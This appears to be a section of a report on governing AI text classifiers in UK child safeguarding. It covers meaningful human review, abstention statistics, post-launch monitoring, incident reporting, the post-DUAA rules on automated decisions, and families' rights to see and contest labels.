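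The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what the regulator considers meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the decision, and understand the system's logic and limits. She must step in before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what she did. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London local government, similarly calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent.

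These criteria don't include a minimum time per report, but a reviewer with three hours for 60 reports has three minutes to read each one and record a decision. During the silent trial, managers should measure how long a proper reading takes and set the workload from that. If managers later raise the workload because the program seems reliable, reviewers will no longer be working under the conditions managers tested.

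The reviewer also needs the full record to find what the program missed or what an AI summary, such as the Disclosure and Barring Service's, left out. Quotations that link to the surrounding page help her check only the labels the program gave.

Workers must be able to reject a label in practice. If a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject a label but not to accept it, she has a reason to accept it. The agency can check for this by comparing how many flags a team rejects with the error rate found in testing. If precision in testing was 90 percent, a team that reviews 400 flags should reject about 40, and a team that rejects none is probably not reviewing them. Managers could also add a few closed or invented cases with deliberately wrong labels and count how many the team catches. For a sample of live reports, workers could record their own view before they see the label, which would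 show how often the label changes their minds.

Staff should also check a random sample of the reports that the program ranked low, to estimate how many cases it missed. This sampling does not replace human review of the other reports, as the ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient because unchecked decisions still have no meaningful human involvement.

### Letting the program abstain

A program can return "unclear" instead of a label when the text supports two answers, when its score is close to the cut-off, or when two runs give different labels. A person then reads the record.

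Abstention can make test results look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 records include 100 true cases, and the program abstains on 150 records, marking them "unclear". Those 150 contain 30 of the true cases. The program finds 63 of the other 70, so its recall on the records it labels is 90 percent. But it has found only 63 percent of all the true cases, and the 30 marked "unclear" will be found only if someone reads those records. A test report should give the number of abstentions and the number of true cases among them. If staff don't have time to read the 150 records, the agency should count those 30 cases as missed.

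### Monitoring after launch

Arizona's child protection department has a program that finds passages in its policy manual. When the department moved the program to a newer model, accuracy fell at first, and the team had to retest it with users and adjust its prompts. Schwartz adds that even small updates could change the tone and apparent confidence of the answers. A worker who gets the wrong policy may notice quickly, but a drop in a classifier's recall could go unnoticed because missed cases produce no alerts.

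An agency should repeat its tests after any change to the model or prompt. It can keep a fixed set of records with agreed labels and compare the old and new versions record by record, since two versions with the same accuracy may miss different children. The team should not use these records to improve the prompt, or the prompt will gradually fit the test. Schwartz says that revalidating after every update from a cloud provider is often impractical, which strengthens the case for a fixed version or a local model.

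A model needs monitoring even if it stays the same, because forms, vocabulary and the mix of families change. Perron and colleagues recommend regular audits of samples against human review, but set no frequency. In recruitment, the ICO expects monthly reviews for bias, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Monthly audits seem a sensible starting point here too.

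If readers check 100 random unflagged records a month for a year and find no missed cases among the 1,200, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases in unflagged records falls to about 0.25 percent, provided that the program and the records haven't changed much. The agency should also track the share of records the program flags, how often it abstains, and how often staff overrule it, with separate figures for different communities where there are enough records. A sudden rise in flags after a new referral form arrives would justify an immediate check.

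Somebody must have the power to act on the results. Arizona's governance council draws members from across the department, meets monthly and reports to the director. Its team also tracks "rage clicks", the repeated clicks of frustrated workers. An agency using a classifier could decide in advance to suspend any label whose recall falls below the pass mark in an audit, and return to the old procedure until it has fixed the label. Staff need enough practice in the old procedure to be able to go back to it.

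#### Reporting incidents

Workers should be able to report a wrong label in a few seconds from the screen where it appears. The report should store the original text, the label and any quotation, the model and prompt versions, and what the worker saw and did. If a child later comes to harm, a safeguarding review can use these details to establish whether the label affected the response. Without them, the reviewer might run the current model and prompt and get a different label.

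When staff confirm an error, they should search for others like it. If the program missed a threat because the family used a local expression, staff can look for that expression in other unflagged reports and check on those families before anyone rewrites the prompt. The number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety, because workers see false alarms every day but may never learn about a missed case, and a month without reports may mean only that staff have stopped filing them.

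### The law on automated decisions

UK law on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. They apply when a program makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules are not retroactive.

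The older approach remains relevant in the EU. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR is very similar to the UK's former article, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely prohibiting such decisions. It has applied since May 2018. (The EU also has an AI Act, with separate duties for systems that it classes as high-risk.)

The ICO's examples come from areas such as lending, housing and employment, so applying the UK rules to child protection involves some inference.

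| Use | Do the rules on automated decisions apply? |
|---|---|
| Learning from past cases | Normally no, because the labels feed into totals and nobody decides anything about a particular family |
| Following open cases | Normally no, if a worker reads the notes and decides what to do. Yes, if the software closes a case or ends a service by itself |
| Triage | Probably yes, if nobody reads reports with a low label. Less certain, if staff read every report and the label only changes the order |

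The ICO counts any outcome as a decision if the system evaluated personal information to reach it and it may influence later action. A place in a queue could meet that definition. Whether it is significant depends on the consequences. The ICO lists access to essential public services among the effects to consider, and a decision that hardly matters to most people may be significant for children at risk. A delay of an hour would probably not be significant, but a delay of several weeks might be.

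The relaxation makes less difference to child protection than to most fields. Nearly every safeguarding record contains Article 9 data, such as health information, and Article 22B still restricts fully automated significant decisions that use such data. An agency would need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that allows the decision. Consent is unrealistic when a teacher has reported a parent, so a council would normally have to show that the law requires or authorises the automated decision. A charity can't rely on the newer "recognised legitimate interest" basis for fully automated significant decisions.

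Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* criticised the reform for removing the former right from every other kind of decision. Most families in safeguarding records keep much of the old protection because of the kind of data those records contain.

Some details may still change. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a statutory code is also in preparation.

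### How a family can see and contest a label

When a program alone makes a significant decision about someone, Article 22C requires the agency to give them information about it and let them respond, have a human intervene, and contest the decision. These rights don't apply if a worker was meaningfully involved. A mother may therefore have weaker rights over a label that influenced a social worker than over one that triggered a decision automatically, even if both labels were equally wrong.

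She can still use general data protection rights to ask for a copy of her information and for inaccurate facts to be corrected. Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have also needed a procedure for data protection complaints. Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* places this duty in section 164A of the Data Protection Act 2018. But she can't challenge a label if she doesn't know it exists. The agency should tell families that it uses a classifier. When it discloses a file, it should include each label with the supporting text, the date and the reviewer's name.

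Releasing a file can put people in danger. If a father asks for his file, a "domestic violence" label could reveal that his partner or child has spoken to a teacher. A worker who knows the case should decide what each person can safely see, and the agency may have to withhold labels as well as text.

The right response to a challenge depends on whether the label misreads the record or the record itself is disputed. Nadia could point to the words "two years ago" in the health visitor's report, and staff could correct the label the same day. If a father denies a neighbour's claim that he was drunk, no test of the program can show who is right, so the label should be "alleged", with his denial beside it.

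Staff also have to correct every copy of a wrong label. Nadia's may be in the queue, an AI summary, her case history and the data for the next version of the program. The agency should replace it everywhere, keep the old version only in a restricted log, and reconsider any decision that relied on it. She should receive a written answer from someone who did not approve the original label.
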